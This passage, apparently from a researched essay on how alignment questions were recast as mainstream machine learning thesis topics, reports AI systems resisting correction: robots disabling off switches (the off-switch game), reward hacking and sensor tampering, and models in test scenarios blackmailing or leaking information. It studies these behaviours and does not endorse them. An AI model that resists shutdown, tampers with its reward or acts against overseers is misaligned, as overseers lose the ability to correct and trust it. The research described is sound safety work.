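| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

The least confident robot still defers to the person. It would shut itself down instead if the person were wrong more than about 43% of the time. The robot that is 90% confident acts at once, because the person's mistakes would do more harm than their oversight would prevent. It defers only when the error rate is below about 18%. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, so any chance that the person will make a mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch.

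Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model of error, in which people are less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. With moderate error, for example, a person might block the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −20 action only 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 3.4 to the least confident robot. The researchers found that a robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the true value of the action. The incentive shrinks as overriding the robot causes a greater loss.

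They did not claim that this fully answers the objection. They thought the robot should ignore the person in some cases, as when a self-driving car takes a toddler to nursery school. They wrote that it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". But a badly designed robot might also ignore competent adults.

Making the robot extremely uncertain would not solve the problem, because the robot would then be of little use. In the researchers' calculations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty lost more value when the robot had more actions to choose among. They also assumed that the person's decision was the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, get the information from them, and then decide for itself.

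Russell acknowledged in 2020 that a robot could still resist shutdown if it wrongly believed it already knew people's preferences perfectly. He described the result as a partial solution that made the problem easier to discuss in technical terms. That seems fair. The result shows which assumptions lead a robot to allow itself to be switched off, and other researchers could challenge them one at a time, but it doesn't show how to build a safe robot.

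Several projects soon followed, each about the right size for a thesis chapter. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworked the off-switch problem using standard methods for games in which players lack information. At Berkeley, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues studied when a robot should obey orders, and concluded that neither perfect obedience nor constant refusal gives the best results. Another project treated a designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. A robot built on this principle would be cautious in unfamiliar places.

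### What one center could not do

The most obvious limit was the number of students. Russell reported that a record six doctoral students joined in autumn 2020 to work with him and Dragan, so no more than five can have joined them in any earlier year. By then the center had roughly 25 doctoral students, nine faculty investigators and 18 affiliated professors. CHAI (2022) repeated the faculty figures in wording copied from the 2020 report, so they may not come from a new count.

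Funding partly limited how many students the center could take on. At roughly $60,000 a year per student, the entire 2016 grant could have supported about eighteen students at a time, and the center also had to pay for postdocs, staff and workshops. Taking on more students would also have required more professors with time to advise them, which a research grant cannot quickly provide.

The center's investigators at other universities added less supervision than the list of names suggests. Griffiths moved from Berkeley to Princeton. Singh Baveja at Michigan co-wrote a 2017 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which is close to the center's own subject. But the center's publication list also includes Halpern's work on how networks of computers choose a leader, which a student interested in alignment would have found less useful. Professors can reasonably join a center and continue most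 of their existing research. An applicant to Cornell or Michigan would still have had to ask what each investigator there was prepared to supervise.

Students who wanted Russell as an advisor also had to get into one of the strongest AI departments in the world, while machine learning was attracting more and more applicants. An admissions committee that understood alignment could appreciate a good proposal, but it still compared the applicant's grades, letters and publications with everyone else's. CHAI did not help capable students whom Berkeley rejected or who could not move to California, unless they could take part some other way.

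The center also took interns in 2017 and 2018, and CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) says that each could pursue a research project with a doctoral student as mentor. About 30 people attended the first annual workshop in May 2017, and 50 came the next year. Shah's weekly summaries of alignment research began as emails within the center, and according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, he made them public in April 2018. The internships, workshops and summaries gave students elsewhere information and contacts, but not an advisor who could sign off on a thesis.

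The center also concentrated on one part of alignment. Nearly all its best-known papers from 2016 to 2018 are about machines that are uncertain what a person wants and learn it from the person's behavior. This focus suited Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, who had worked on learning from demonstrations or on human–robot interaction, and it gave the students a shared set of problems. But a student with a different idea of what made AI dangerous would find fewer people to discuss it with.

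Russell's plans for 2020 onwards included much of what the early papers left out, such as machines that serve many people with conflicting wishes, several machines built by different companies, people whose preferences change, and agents that can alter their own workings. Hutter's students had been studying some of these questions for years. Russell wrote that most AI researchers would probably not give up fixed objectives until someone showed that the alternative worked in practice.

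Russell seems to have supervised a wider range of work than he published himself. Filan, for example, studied the internal workings of neural networks under him. Russell and Critch also taught a course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in autumn 2018. It is hard to tell how much expert guidance students received on subjects further from Russell's own.

The center's largest effect on the supply of advisors may have come through its students, but mostly too late for anyone seeking an advisor in the 2010s. Sadigh, one of the willing supervisors counted earlier, was teaching at Stanford by 2018, but she had done her doctorate in another lab, so CHAI deserves only part of the credit. Fisac became a professor at Princeton in 2020. Hadfield-Menell was due to start at MIT in July 2021, according to CHAI (2020), and as far as Russell knew, he was the first person a major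 university had hired as a professor after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI.

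## How did students recast alignment questions as robustness, interpretability or safe reinforcement learning?

A student who could not get to Canberra or Berkeley could still work on part of the alignment problem by recasting it as a question in an accepted machine learning topic, so that an advisor, a committee and reviewers could judge it. Papers and thesis records are good evidence of what such students worked on, but few of the students wrote down why they chose it.

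### From a worry to a thesis topic

Nobody seems to have published a method for recasting alignment questions at the time, but the resulting work suggests four steps. First, a student starts with a worry about advanced AI, for example that a very capable system will act with complete confidence even in a situation unlike anything in its training.

The next step is to find a current system that fails in a similar way. In an interview recorded by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, a researcher who had worked at Baidu and Google, described speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American speakers with no background noise but terribly on accented or noisy speech.

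The student then describes the failure in terms of an accepted topic. Here that would be robustness, or more narrowly calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The last step is to add a measure familiar to reviewers. Suppose a speech recogniser assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 words. Its confidence is justified if it gets 900 right on clean recordings, but if it gets only 600 right on noisy ones, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A student who cuts that gap to 10 points without making the recogniser worse on clean speech has a result that any reviewer can check, even one who rejects the idea of superintelligence.

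The result applies only to what the speech recogniser and the imagined future system have in common. A recogniser has no plans and no ability to resist correction, so this thesis would not address those parts of the worry.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) recast five alignment questions in this way. Two of its six authors, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, were still doctoral students. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a machine learning system.

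"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted accidents by their cause. The designers may have given the system the wrong objective. They may know the right objective but be unable to check the system's behavior against it often enough, because checking takes a person's time. Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm because it is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data. The paper illustrated its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

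| Problem | What the robot might do | Related accepted topics | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Transfer learning | Move a block past vases that are in new places each time, with no explicit instruction to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Adversarial training, computer security | Let an agent distort its own perceptions, and test whether it still does the real task |
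| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because it cannot ask about every object | Semi-supervised and active learning | Show the agent its reward in only 10% of attempts, and see whether it learns almost as fast |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning | Build simple test worlds whose dangers a careful agent could predict |
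| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Anomaly detection, transfer learning | Train a speech recogniser that knows when it is uncertain about noisy or accented speech |

Amodei and his co-authors chose present-day examples deliberately, writing that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could lead to needless speculation. Olah (2016) made a similar complaint about earlier discussion when he announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Amodei told Conn that he had read Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk from outside machine learning, and found their work thought-provoking. But he believed that researchers studying how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people were already building.

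He had also found that earlier work on these failures was scattered across largely unrelated literatures and often concerned a single application. A student could have spent months collecting it. The paper brought much of it together, citing nearly 170 sources.

The discussion of side effects shows how hard it could be to define a worry precisely. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers could penalise breaking vases, but they cannot list everything else the robot might damage. More generally, they could penalise any change to the room. But if the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its original state, the robot also loses points when a person takes a book off a shelf, so it has a reason to stop her.

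The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot then gets no penalty for the missing book, because the person would have taken it anyway. But "doing nothing" is not always safe or even well defined, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designers describe the room, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing.

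Another proposal was to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future environment. An agent that can press or not press a button has two options, so the button adds at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, even if pressing it cuts the power to a million homes. A penalty on empowerment would therefore miss most of the danger. It could even encourage a robot to break a vase now to lose the option of breaking it later. A student could work on these flaws without first settling what a superintelligent machine would be like.

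Some of the five problems were easier to turn into a thesis than others. Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier research on safe exploration and distributional shift, and called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five. They found much less on side effects and reward hacking, where they mostly tried to define the problem and suggest preliminary approaches. So a student who proposed a thesis on safe exploration could show an advisor an established literature, including a 2015 survey in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, while one who proposed side effects would have had to defend the definition first.

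The paper still let both students show an advisor a problem statement from researchers at well-known laboratories, a review of earlier work and an experiment to start with. Two months later, Leike's syllabus listed it first among the four documents where doctoral students could find relevant problems. No one appears to have recorded how many students showed it to a professor, or how many professors it persuaded.

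The practice predates *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out in June 2016. Steinhardt had published his own case for near-term safety research in 2015, and the paper's bibliography already included Felix Berkenkamp's research on safe learning for robots.

### When to turn to safety

In his 2016 syllabus, Leike suggested that students leave safety work until about the last year or two of the PhD. He also advised undergraduates to choose a thesis by supervisor, not necessarily by topic, and to work on something the supervisor found interesting, because they would get more feedback.

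By 2018 Leike thought that some people might sensibly wait until after the PhD to start safety research. He told Wiblin and Harris that people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed, and that the degree mattered mainly for the research skills it taught. Some students worried that ordinary machine learning research would make AI more capable without making it safer. Leike thought this concern was overemphasised and told them to concentrate on building their careers.

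Leike said in that interview that safety and machine learning questions called for the same tools. If so, many safety questions needed little recasting. One of his examples was that an attacker can make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker does not need a copy of the network, because a change that fools one network often fools another trained on the same data. This was already a popular research topic by then, and a student could propose it to a machine learning professor without recasting it.

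Leike's claim fits side effects less well, since he was not sure what the term meant. Researchers can use the same tools on both questions and still struggle to agree on what one of them means.

A student who recast an alignment question could also work on a relevant topic from the start, while one who waited could run short of time. An American student who started in 2013 and followed the syllabus would have turned to safety between about 2016 and 2018. By then the student would have had useful skills and probably an advisor's trust, but little time left and perhaps an approved thesis proposal on something else.

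### Robustness: Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford

Steinhardt, who worked with Percy Liang, left the fullest record of his reasons. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), which he wrote for other researchers while a doctoral student, he said that AI deserved as much safety engineering as a bridge, even in the short term. He tentatively concluded that it also deserved extra precautions in the long term.

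On the first question, he argued that machine learning models were hard to understand and easily broken. One program for identifying names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset but only 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. On the second, he thought that a highly capable AI could gain a great deal of power while pursuing too narrow a goal. He expected AI to acquire knowledge more easily than values, because a false belief will eventually lead to a wrong prediction that the system can learn from, but the system may never encounter evidence that its values are wrong.

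Steinhardt then argued that researchers could reduce these long-term risks with work they could do immediately, and that this work would often improve existing systems too. He published this argument, which is the reasoning behind recasting, a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Steinhardt's thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), addressed the narrower question of how an algorithm can learn when some of its data are outliers, whether through error or because an attacker put them there. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) had introduced a similar problem in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, on the premise that most theory assumes reliable training data and most methods in practical use are brittle. Accepting that premise requires no opinion about advanced AI.

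A small case shows the difficulty. Suppose 95 of 100 measurements are genuine, all of them lie between 9 and 11, and their average is 10. An attacker sets the other five to 1,000. The mean of all 100 is then

(95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000) / 100 = 59.5

The attacker can push the mean as far as they like by choosing larger numbers. But the median stays between 9 and 11, because it lies halfway between the 50th and 51st values in order of size, and both are genuine.

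The thesis gives a general condition, introduced in *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017), under which such an estimate is possible. A set of points is resilient if removing any small fraction of them hardly changes its mean. In the example, removing any five genuine points moves the mean of the remaining 90 by at most 5/90, or about 0.056.

Now suppose someone who does not know which points are genuine finds any set of 95 of the 100 points that passes the same test. At most five of these points are corrupted, so at least 90 are also in the genuine set. The mean of the shared points is within 0.056 of the mean of each set, so the two sets' means differ by at most about 0.11, and the estimate is between 9.89 and 10.11. Passing the test therefore limits how far any corrupted points in the chosen set can move the estimate.

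This proves that the data contain enough information for a good answer, but it is a poor way to find one because there are too many combinations to check. There are more than 75 million ways to choose 95 points from 100, and about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 950 from 1,000 if 50 are corrupt. The second part of the thesis is therefore about efficient algorithms.

Efficient algorithms matter most when each data point consists of many measurements, because simple remedies such as the median then stop working well. For example, each point in a very large dataset might have 10,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attacker corrupts 5% of the points by setting all their measurements to 1. None of these values is unusual, and each corrupted point is √10,000 = 100 from the centre, about as far as a typical genuine point.

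Even so, the attack moves the average of every measurement by 0.05, which adds up to a total error of 0.05 × 100 = 5. Taking the median of each measurement separately is slightly worse, with an error of about 6.6. But the corrupted points all lie in the same direction from the centre, and in that direction the variance of the data is more than 400 times what it should be. An algorithm can search for such directions and reduce the influence of the points responsible if it is given a limit on how widely genuine data can spread. Steinhardt's algorithms likewise need limits on the data's moments, which measure spread.

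According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, classical statisticians had worked out most of what was possible in principle but left the computational problem unsolved for high-dimensional data. Steinhardt could therefore contribute to an old and respectable subject. Liang's two colleagues on the thesis committee, John Duchi and Gregory Valiant, had both written papers with Steinhardt and were well placed to judge the thesis.

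The thesis does not address how a system could learn human values, the first research direction listed in his essay. Its guarantees also do not make a misguided objective safe, since a system could ignore every corrupted data point and still pursue the wrong goal. The genuine data also have to be representative. A model trained on office photographs may fail in a factory even if none of its training data are corrupt.

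Another paper from Steinhardt's doctorate comes closer to the factory problem. He and Liang studied how to estimate a model's error rate in a new setting without labelled answers from that setting. In a simplified version, three detectors each answer yes or no. Their mistakes are independent, and each detector is as likely to be wrong when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Suppose the first agrees with the second 74% of the time and with the third 66% of the time, and the second and third agree 62% of the time.

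Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these numbers is the product of two detectors' scores, where a detector's score is twice its accuracy minus 1. The square of the first detector's score is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its score is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to check the detectors' answers. But if all three detectors tend to make the same mistakes, the method will overestimate their accuracy.

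Steinhardt was open about his interest in advanced AI. He thanked his advisor, Liang, and others for comments on a draft of the 2015 essay. His student homepage links to the essay and mentions his interest in "the long-term impacts of AI". It gives his main research interest as algorithms that are reliable and easy for people to reason about. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) lists him as a science advisor to the funder, which was then investigating the risks of advanced AI.

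That is good evidence that he cared about long-term risk and believed near-term research could reduce it. He did not quite say that he chose robust statistics for that reason, and the subject attracts plenty of people without that concern. But the order of his publications suggests that he may have. Until 2015 most were about other machine learning problems, such as making predictions with complex structure, and from 2016 many were about unreliable data and attacks. He had built conventional expertise first, much as Leike later advised.

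### Interpretability: Victoria Krakovna at Harvard

The argument for interpretability as alignment research is that people who understand how a system reaches its decisions have a better chance of noticing a dangerous one in time. Steinhardt made this argument in his essay, which included transparency among its research directions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave students less help in making this case, because it listed transparency with privacy and fairness as a related subject rather than as one of its five problems.

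Victoria Krakovna, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, finished a doctorate in statistics at Harvard in 2016 with the thesis *Building Interpretable Models*. It started from the premise that people often need to know which features of the data matter to a prediction, as well as whether it is accurate.

One of Krakovna's methods, developed with her advisor Jun Liu and another colleague, sorts the features of a dataset into small trees that show how they depend on one another. In medical data, for example, a tree might link two test results that tend to rise together. The method separates trees that help predict the outcome from trees that do not. It then samples many possible arrangements to distinguish features that matter in nearly all of them from features that matter in only a few. Krakovna found that the method was competitive with others on standard tests of classification and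 choosing relevant features. It also produced a diagram that a person could inspect.

She also worked on neural networks that process sequences, such as text. These networks store earlier input as a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret. She and Finale Doshi-Velez combined such a network with a hidden Markov model, an older and simpler method that assumes a sequence moves among a limited number of unseen states. A person can colour each part of a passage by its most likely state and look for patterns, such as a state that usually appears at the ends of words.

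The combined model feeds the simple model's estimates into the network's final layer, so the network can learn mainly what the simple model misses. On text and medical records, a small combined model usually predicted better than a network of the same size on its own, especially when data was limited. The two parts also captured partly different information.

The thesis therefore showed that some models could become easier to inspect without losing accuracy, but not how to determine a capable agent's intentions or tell whether it was misleading its inspectors. In the combined model, the network's contribution remained hard to understand and would probably grow as tasks got harder. Reviewers also had agreed measures of how well a model predicted, but no comparable measure of how well a person understood it.

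Krakovna was clearly interested in advanced AI while she was a student. She had helped to found an organisation concerned with it, she contributed to Leike's syllabus, and Amodei and colleagues thanked her for detailed feedback on their paper. Her thesis fits the pattern of recasting, but her interest in AI risk does not establish why she chose the topic, since a statistician also has ordinary reasons to want models that doctors can understand.

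### Safe reinforcement learning: a limit on damage

Safe reinforcement learning limits the damage an agent does during training or use. People concerned about advanced AI worry that an agent learning by trial and error may make an irreversible mistake. Existing robots have a milder version of this problem. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot learn to avoid the ground by hitting it repeatedly.

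Engineers often deal with this by programming an override, so that the helicopter climbs whenever it gets too low. This works if there are only a few dangers and the designers know all of them. Designers probably cannot list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid, so they need a more general method.

One standard formulation is the constrained decision problem. The designers specify a reward and, separately, a measure of damage. If *R*(π) is the expected reward of a policy π and *D*(π) is its expected damage, the agent has to

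maximise *R*(π) subject to *D*(π) ≤ *d*

where *d* is the most damage the designers will accept on average. Suppose a warehouse robot has two policies and may break no more than 0.5 items a day on average:

| Policy | Deliveries per day | Items broken per day, on average | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 1.0 | No |
| Careful | 80 | 0.1 | Yes |

A robot that maximises only deliveries chooses the fast policy. With the limit, it has to choose the careful policy, which makes 20 fewer deliveries.

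The designers could instead subtract a fixed number of points from the reward for each broken item. The fast policy makes 20 more deliveries and breaks 0.9 more items, so the robot switches to the careful policy only if the penalty per broken item exceeds the reward for 20/0.9, or about 22, deliveries. Few people could guess that number in advance, and a warehouse manager may find it much easier to say how many breakages are acceptable.

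The limit can still lead to behaviour that the manager did not expect. If the robot may choose between the policies at random each day, it does best to use the fast one on four days in nine. It then breaks exactly 0.5 items a day on average and makes about 89 deliveries. Very different kinds of damage can also have the same average. One accident that destroys 1,000 items every 2,000 days also averages 0.5 a day, and the manager might mind it far more than regular small breakages.

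For this reason, some researchers limited the probability of a very bad outcome or tried to improve the worst case. Berkenkamp's doctoral work at ETH Zurich took a related approach to tuning robot controllers. It kept performance and safety as separate functions and was designed to satisfy the safety limits with high probability while the robot was still learning.

The algorithm uses the trials so far to predict how safe an untried setting will be and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose a safety score below 0 means a crash. If the algorithm predicts a score of 5 for one setting, give or take 2, even the pessimistic estimate of 3 is safe, so the robot may try it. Another setting might have a higher predicted score of 8, give or take 10, but its pessimistic estimate is −2, so the robot must not try it yet. Trials of nearby settings may later reduce the uncertainty enough to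 allow it.

This is stricter than the warehouse limit, which applies to an average and doesn't cover the period before the robot has learned a good policy. But the method needs at least one safe setting to start from, and it assumes that similar settings have similar results. If results worsen sharply somewhere between two safe settings, the robot could still try an unsafe one.

Both methods help an agent do well within a limit that people have set, but neither determines what that limit should be. The designers have to know what counts as damage and be able to measure it, and much of the alignment problem arises because they often cannot. An agent that can tamper with its reward sensor, like the robot in Everitt's shower example, could also tamper with a damage sensor.

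Berkenkamp's topic and his Open Philanthropy funding are consistent with his having recast an alignment question. But Open Philanthropy may have funded him for reasons he did not share, and anyone who works with flying robots has a good reason to prevent crashes. Without a statement from him about advanced AI, his project shows only that an alignment student could have written such a thesis.

### Choosing a tractable question or hiding a motive

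The recorded cases of recasting seem more like students choosing questions they could hope to answer than students deceiving their professors. Deception would mean giving an advisor a false reason for the project or concealing one the advisor would want to know. A student who chooses a tractable part of a problem may have two sincere reasons for the same project, and the project has to succeed by ordinary standards whatever the student's motive.

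Steinhardt's case is clearly of the second kind, since Liang had read his views on AI risk, which Steinhardt also made public on his homepage. Amodei and colleagues were open as well. They discussed work on superintelligence in their paper and wrote that they expected their five problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable. David Krueger, who went on to write a thesis on alignment and generalization, did not hide his opinions from his lab.

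Other students may have kept quiet about their interest in alignment, but those who hid it well would have left little evidence. A student who mentioned only self-driving cars in a proposal may have feared ridicule, or may have thought cars were the better example.

Stephen Casper and Rachel Freedman later gave more explicit advice about suiting the explanation to the audience, though neither told students to say anything they didn't believe. On AI Safety Support's 2021 panel, Casper said that students could often present safety topics as solutions to near-term problems, and he recommended being as good at talking about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence. Freedman suggested that applicants pitch their interests as an extension of a professor's recent work.

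Dan Hendrycks, who began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, described the approach as a strategy for changing the field. He wrote publicly in the *Alignment Newsletter* that he would try to win researchers over with "interesting problems" rather than philosophical arguments about alignment, and to make safety work prestigious.

Steinhardt and John Schulman helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which grouped its five problems under accidents. Five years later, both contributed to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which had "Alignment" as one of its four headings. In a summary of that paper, Hendrycks (2023) names Dawn Song and Steinhardt as his doctoral advisors. Steinhardt had joined Berkeley's faculty in 2019.

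## Did recasting change what was studied?

Recasting probably steered students towards questions that reviewers could score and away from corrigibility (an agent's acceptance of correction), deception and power-seeking. The size of the effect is uncertain because many of them might have chosen the same topics anyway. The evidence is mainly one researcher's ratings of research areas, statistical studies of safety tests from the 2020s, and what the students of the 2010s did next.

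### The questions with few theses

Nobody seems to have counted theses on corrigibility, deception or power-seeking, but few are known from before 2019. Students at Berkeley studied corrigibility through the off-switch game, and Hutter's students studied agents that tamper with their rewards, but both groups had advisors who accepted alignment as a subject.

Students elsewhere would have found these questions hard to turn into experiments. Few systems of the time could deceive anyone, and researchers had no agreed way to score deception.

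Readers of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known list of recast problems, could also ignore advanced AI. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch suggested reading the paper while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous, and he thought it "reads perfectly" that way. He meant this partly as praise, since such a paper can win over people who disagree about the risk. But a student could also work through the whole list without asking whether a solution would hold for a system that resisted correction.

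Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. One reason, they said, was that most work relevant to existential risk also applies to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those. They called this "a feature, not a bug", because it makes collaboration easier. They also blamed science fiction for putting academics off, and computer scientists' habit of writing only about the benefits of new technology.

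Critch and Krueger's report describes 29 research directions, including interpretability, calibrated confidence and preference learning, and gives the possible side effects of each. It covers systems that could transform the world in ways people could not stop, whether or not those systems match human intelligence. Critch and Krueger warned that a safety technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. Thesis committees would not normally have asked students working on robustness which techniques would carry over to more powerful systems, but Critch and Krueger thought the question was a good source of research problems.

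### Critch's scores

In a separate essay that year, Critch scored ten research areas out of ten. "Helpfulness" is how much new contributions to an area would reduce existential risk. "Educational value" is how much a researcher worried about that risk would learn from working in the area. "Neglect" is how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary, so a high score means that an area needs more work. These are the five areas closest to the students' choices:

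| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Critch did not score safe reinforcement learning, and the closest area he did score is minimising side effects. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they make decisions, is close to the work at MIRI.

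The neglect scores are consistent with the idea that researchers do more work on topics that already have an audience. Between 2015 and 2020, the score fell by four points for preference learning, which advertisers also want, and by two for robustness, which companies need before they can sell a product. It fell by only one point for agent foundations. Critch estimated that MIRI had made about half the world's progress in that area, and thought academic work on it had hardly grown in five years.

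His low helpfulness score for robustness is weaker evidence that recasting led students to less useful work. He expected companies to use the results mainly to deploy AI faster, and he gave preference learning, which is central to alignment, the same score for a similar reason. He thought contributions to alignment were generally unhelpful too. He worried more about many AI systems and institutions interacting than about one system obeying one person. By his standard, a student who wrote openly about alignment might have done no better. A student who chose interpretability would have been working in one of the two areas he rated most helpful.

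Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said that he had deferred to almost nobody. Even the robustness score comes with a reason to study the subject. If AI systems make a million decisions, any of which could cause a catastrophe, a 55% chance of avoiding one requires each decision to be about 99.99994% safe on average, since 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. A thousand safe laboratory trials give little reassurance, especially if conditions later change. Whether the systems stay safe after such a change is a robustness question.

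### What safety tests measured

A student who recast a question needed a measure that reviewers trusted, and that measure could track something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether language models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable.

They collected results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the combination of results that varied most between models. For the chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always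 means safer behaviour.

| Subject | Test | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Overseeing systems that know more than people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Robustness to deliberately difficult text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Robustness to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
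| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Not seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |

Ren and colleagues found that the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and treated anything below 40% as low. They concluded that about half the safety tests largely measured capability. A company could train a bigger model, score higher on these tests and call it progress on safety, a practice the researchers named "safetywashing".

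Calibration shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is then

(*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The Brier score, on which lower is better, can favor a more accurate model over a better-calibrated one. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, while an overconfident model that is 99% confident and right 90% of the time scores about 0.10. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy. A student working on calibration who compared models by Brier score could have rewarded accuracy by mistake.

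The study also describes a field that drifted in this way. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later researchers moved to tests more closely tied to capability.

The results are mixed for students who recast their questions. More capable models did worse at avoiding sycophancy and power-seeking, which resemble the questions that few theses addressed, so ordinary progress in AI was not solving those problems. Ordinary progress was not solving jailbreaks either, and research on jailbreaks grew out of robustness. Scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of alignment with human preferences, had one of the highest correlations with model capability, so keeping the word "alignment" did not ensure that a student studied a problem ordinary progress would leave unsolved.

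Ren and colleagues blamed alignment theory for much of the confusion and recommended measurement in its place. One of those colleagues was Hendrycks, who had argued for winning researchers over with interesting problems. Someone who thinks recasting lost sight of the important questions can therefore accept their numbers while rejecting their advice.

A high correlation does not show how much a score rises with capability, so a test on which all models score nearly the same may be hard to exploit even if the correlation is high. The correlations also compare different models, whereas a student often tests one technique on a single model. They describe the models of 2024, and Ren and colleagues thought that some older robustness tests might have measured something distinct in earlier systems. They left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

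### Newer tests

Later work supports the general warning but suggests that any single correlation is less reliable than it looks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety tests for AI agents, run on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. The usual R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. That second figure had been 0.85 when only the first nine models were included.

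Wang and colleagues also found that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge, more than five of the 21 models with usable results scored. The usual score combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The program catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its score is therefore 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or about 0.69.

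In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models behaved worse. The correlation was −0.44 with 21 models but only −0.16 with 40, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers worked independently, ran each model once per test and called their analysis exploratory. Still, such shifts are a reason for caution about Ren and colleagues' results from 26 chat models too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 tests, also found only preliminary evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

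Tests for unexpected behaviour are still scarce. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known problems, using prepared triggers. They also found that safety tests rarely included familiar machine learning problems from robustness research, such as data that differ from the training data. So a good thesis on robustness could succeed in its own field and still have little effect on how people test AI for safety.

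### What the recast work produced

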